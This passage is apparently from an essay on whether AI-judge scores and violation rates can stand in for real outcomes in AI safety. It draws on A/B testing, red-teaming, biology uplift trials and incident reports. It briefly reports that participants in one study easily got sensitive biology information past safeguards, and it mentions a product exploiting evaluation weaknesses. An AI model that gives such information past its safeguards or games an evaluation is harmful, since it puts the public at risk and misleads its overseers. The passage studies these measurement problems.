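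To correct this, people have to label replies from both versions. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) studies how to combine a few expensive labels with many cheap automated ones. In the simplest method, the estimate is the judge's average score on the unlabelled replies, plus the average amount by which people's scores exceed the judge's on the labelled ones. Here, people would find the judge 4.45 points too low on the old version and 6.70 points too low on the new one, and adding these gaps restores the true figures of 63% and 65%. The labelling is still a lot of work. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, it takes about 1,800 good replies from each version to detect that the judge passes 90% of the good replies from one and 87% from the other.

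### Errors that the rule hides

The team stops running A/B tests on the changes it ships once it starts using the rule. If large score gains then stop improving the outcome, the team will have no data to detect this.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considered 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, score gains beyond two points made the outcome worse, as they might if the product had started to exploit weaknesses in the evaluation. The team kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to improve the outcome, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to an A/B test caught the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because the damage was mostly among changes with larger score gains.

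The solution is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship without an A/B test. When the simulated team audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only the changes it already doubts will miss failures among the ones it trusts.

An AI developer would make the same mistake if it paid for expert testing only when a model's violation rate was high, because it would never find out whether the models with low rates were as safe as they seemed.

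### Headlines and clicks

Schultzberg's real example uses headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

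Both measurements were fairly precise. Real differences rather than noise accounted for 93% of the variance in score differences and 74% of the variance in click differences. Even so, the corrected *R*² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a score gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test.

The judge was scoring clarity, and a vague headline can attract clicks because it leaves out the main point, so this result doesn't mean that AI judges can't predict clicks. Schultzberg chose the mismatch to show that a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. A violation rate has the same weakness if it counts over-detailed answers about drugs when the outcome of interest is a biological attack.

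Scores matched outcomes much better at Netflix. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that researchers there used 14 days of data to predict results after 63 days, and the predictions agreed with the results 95% of the time across 1,098 versions in 200 A/B tests. Of the launches that the early data supported, 79% were right.

### Why safety lacks the data

For AI safety, the interventions would be changes to a model or its safeguards, such as another round of safety training or a stricter filter. The developer would need to know how each change affected both the violation rate and the amount of severe harm. Large developers probably make enough changes for this test, but they don't have the data on severe harm.

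Suppose severe harm is so rare that only 1% of the observed variance in outcome changes is real. Under the noise formula, with the support example's other numbers, a true *R*² of 0.6 would be observed as 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.005. To correct for this, the developer would have to subtract the noise, which makes up 99% of the variance, and a 1% error in estimating it would be about as large as the real variance. If no severe harm occurred under any version, the correlation could not be calculated.

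A developer also can't ethically give random users a model it believes to be more dangerous to see whether one of them builds a weapon. If a user did build one and attack, investigators might never connect the attack to the model. And released models are a selected group, because developers hold back the ones that fail their checks. In one of Schultzberg's examples, keeping only the changes with above-average scores made a true *R*² of 0.6 look like 1.

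Training an AI model to predict severe harm from transcripts would not remove the need to observe real outcomes. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, examined a similar idea in medicine, where AI models predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Even accurate predictions can give the wrong answer about a treatment if the way it works doesn't show up in the recording, and researchers can't test whether it does without observing some real outcomes. They can use a few such outcomes to correct the predictions, but AI developers have almost none for the harms that worry them most.

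### Expert attacks as the outcome

Developers could instead use an outcome that is closer to severe harm than the violation rate is, but still common enough to measure. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous, produces the easiest such outcome to collect. One group could attack the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and another could grade the severity of the results.

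The developer would have to use separate conversations for the violation rate and the severity grades. If both came from the same transcripts, a sample that happened to contain unusually bad replies would worsen both and make them look more closely related than they are. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the two measures made a true *R*² of 0.6 appear to be 0.86.

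Using red-teaming results as an outcome assumes that the experts attack as real criminals would and that their grades track real harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that these exercises stop as soon as the model produces harmful text. The testers rarely check whether anyone could use the text, or what that person could have done with a search engine instead.

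### Uplift trials as the outcome

A human uplift trial makes that comparison. Researchers randomly give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then measure how much more the first group can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, run by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers.

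The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

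The AI group appeared to do better on the more common outcomes. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later added an analysis pooling all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). Partial progress may be an early sign of danger, or people with AI may get further before failing at the same obstacle.

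*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on a computer, novices with AI models of about the same generation as those in Active Site's study were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and design problems as novices without them. A developer that treated this figure as a surrogate for laboratory success would have expected a much larger effect than Active Site found. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differed, and it provides only one data point, while the method needs dozens.

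Collecting more trial data would be slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it. The results also become outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, whereas 2026 models were more accurate.

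METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks can be trusted. Most of the costs are fixed, so researchers could include several models in each trial, which would suit a test of surrogacy much better than a series of single-model trials. But at success rates this low, distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 participants per model.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating uplift from benchmark scores with a regression fitted to past trials, which amounts to trial-level surrogacy. There is little data to fit, because only five of the nine public evaluations in their survey report an uplift ratio, and four don't give a sample size. The tasks also range from planning an attack to answering research questions, so pooling them would repeat the mistake of mixing different kinds of change.

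Most uplift trials measure a model's capabilities, while a violation rate partly depends on how often the model refuses. To link the two measures, researchers would have to run trials with safeguards on and vary those safeguards. Safeguards may matter less than developers hope, since 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them.

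Linking uplift to the risk of an actual attack still depends on judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It roughly doubled, to 0.7%, when they imagined a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. But the same group had predicted that 27% of the people with AI in the Active Site trial would succeed, about five times the real figure, so their estimate of outbreak risk, which is much harder to predict, should be treated as very uncertain.

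### Incident reports as the outcome

Incident reports come from real use, so they don't depend on how well an experiment resembles the world. In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biology research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

A developer comparing two models by their incidents has to assume that it detects and reports the same share for both. Better monitoring of the newer model would make it look worse, just as a judge with different error rates can reverse a score. Pressure to report fewer incidents would have the opposite effect, as it may have had at BP's refinery. The developer also needs to adjust for exposure. Five cases are too few to divide among several models.

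### Joining the steps

Even if the violation rate predicts expert-graded severity and expert-graded severity predicts uplift, the violation rate may not predict uplift. Suppose a developer shows the first relationship across a hundred changes and the second across ten. If both relationships are positive with an *R*² of 0.6, the *R*² between the violation rate and uplift could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. If the two *R*² values add up to less than 1, the violation rate could even fall as uplift rises. The developer would have to measure the violation rate and uplift on the same set of changes to find out whether one predicts the other.
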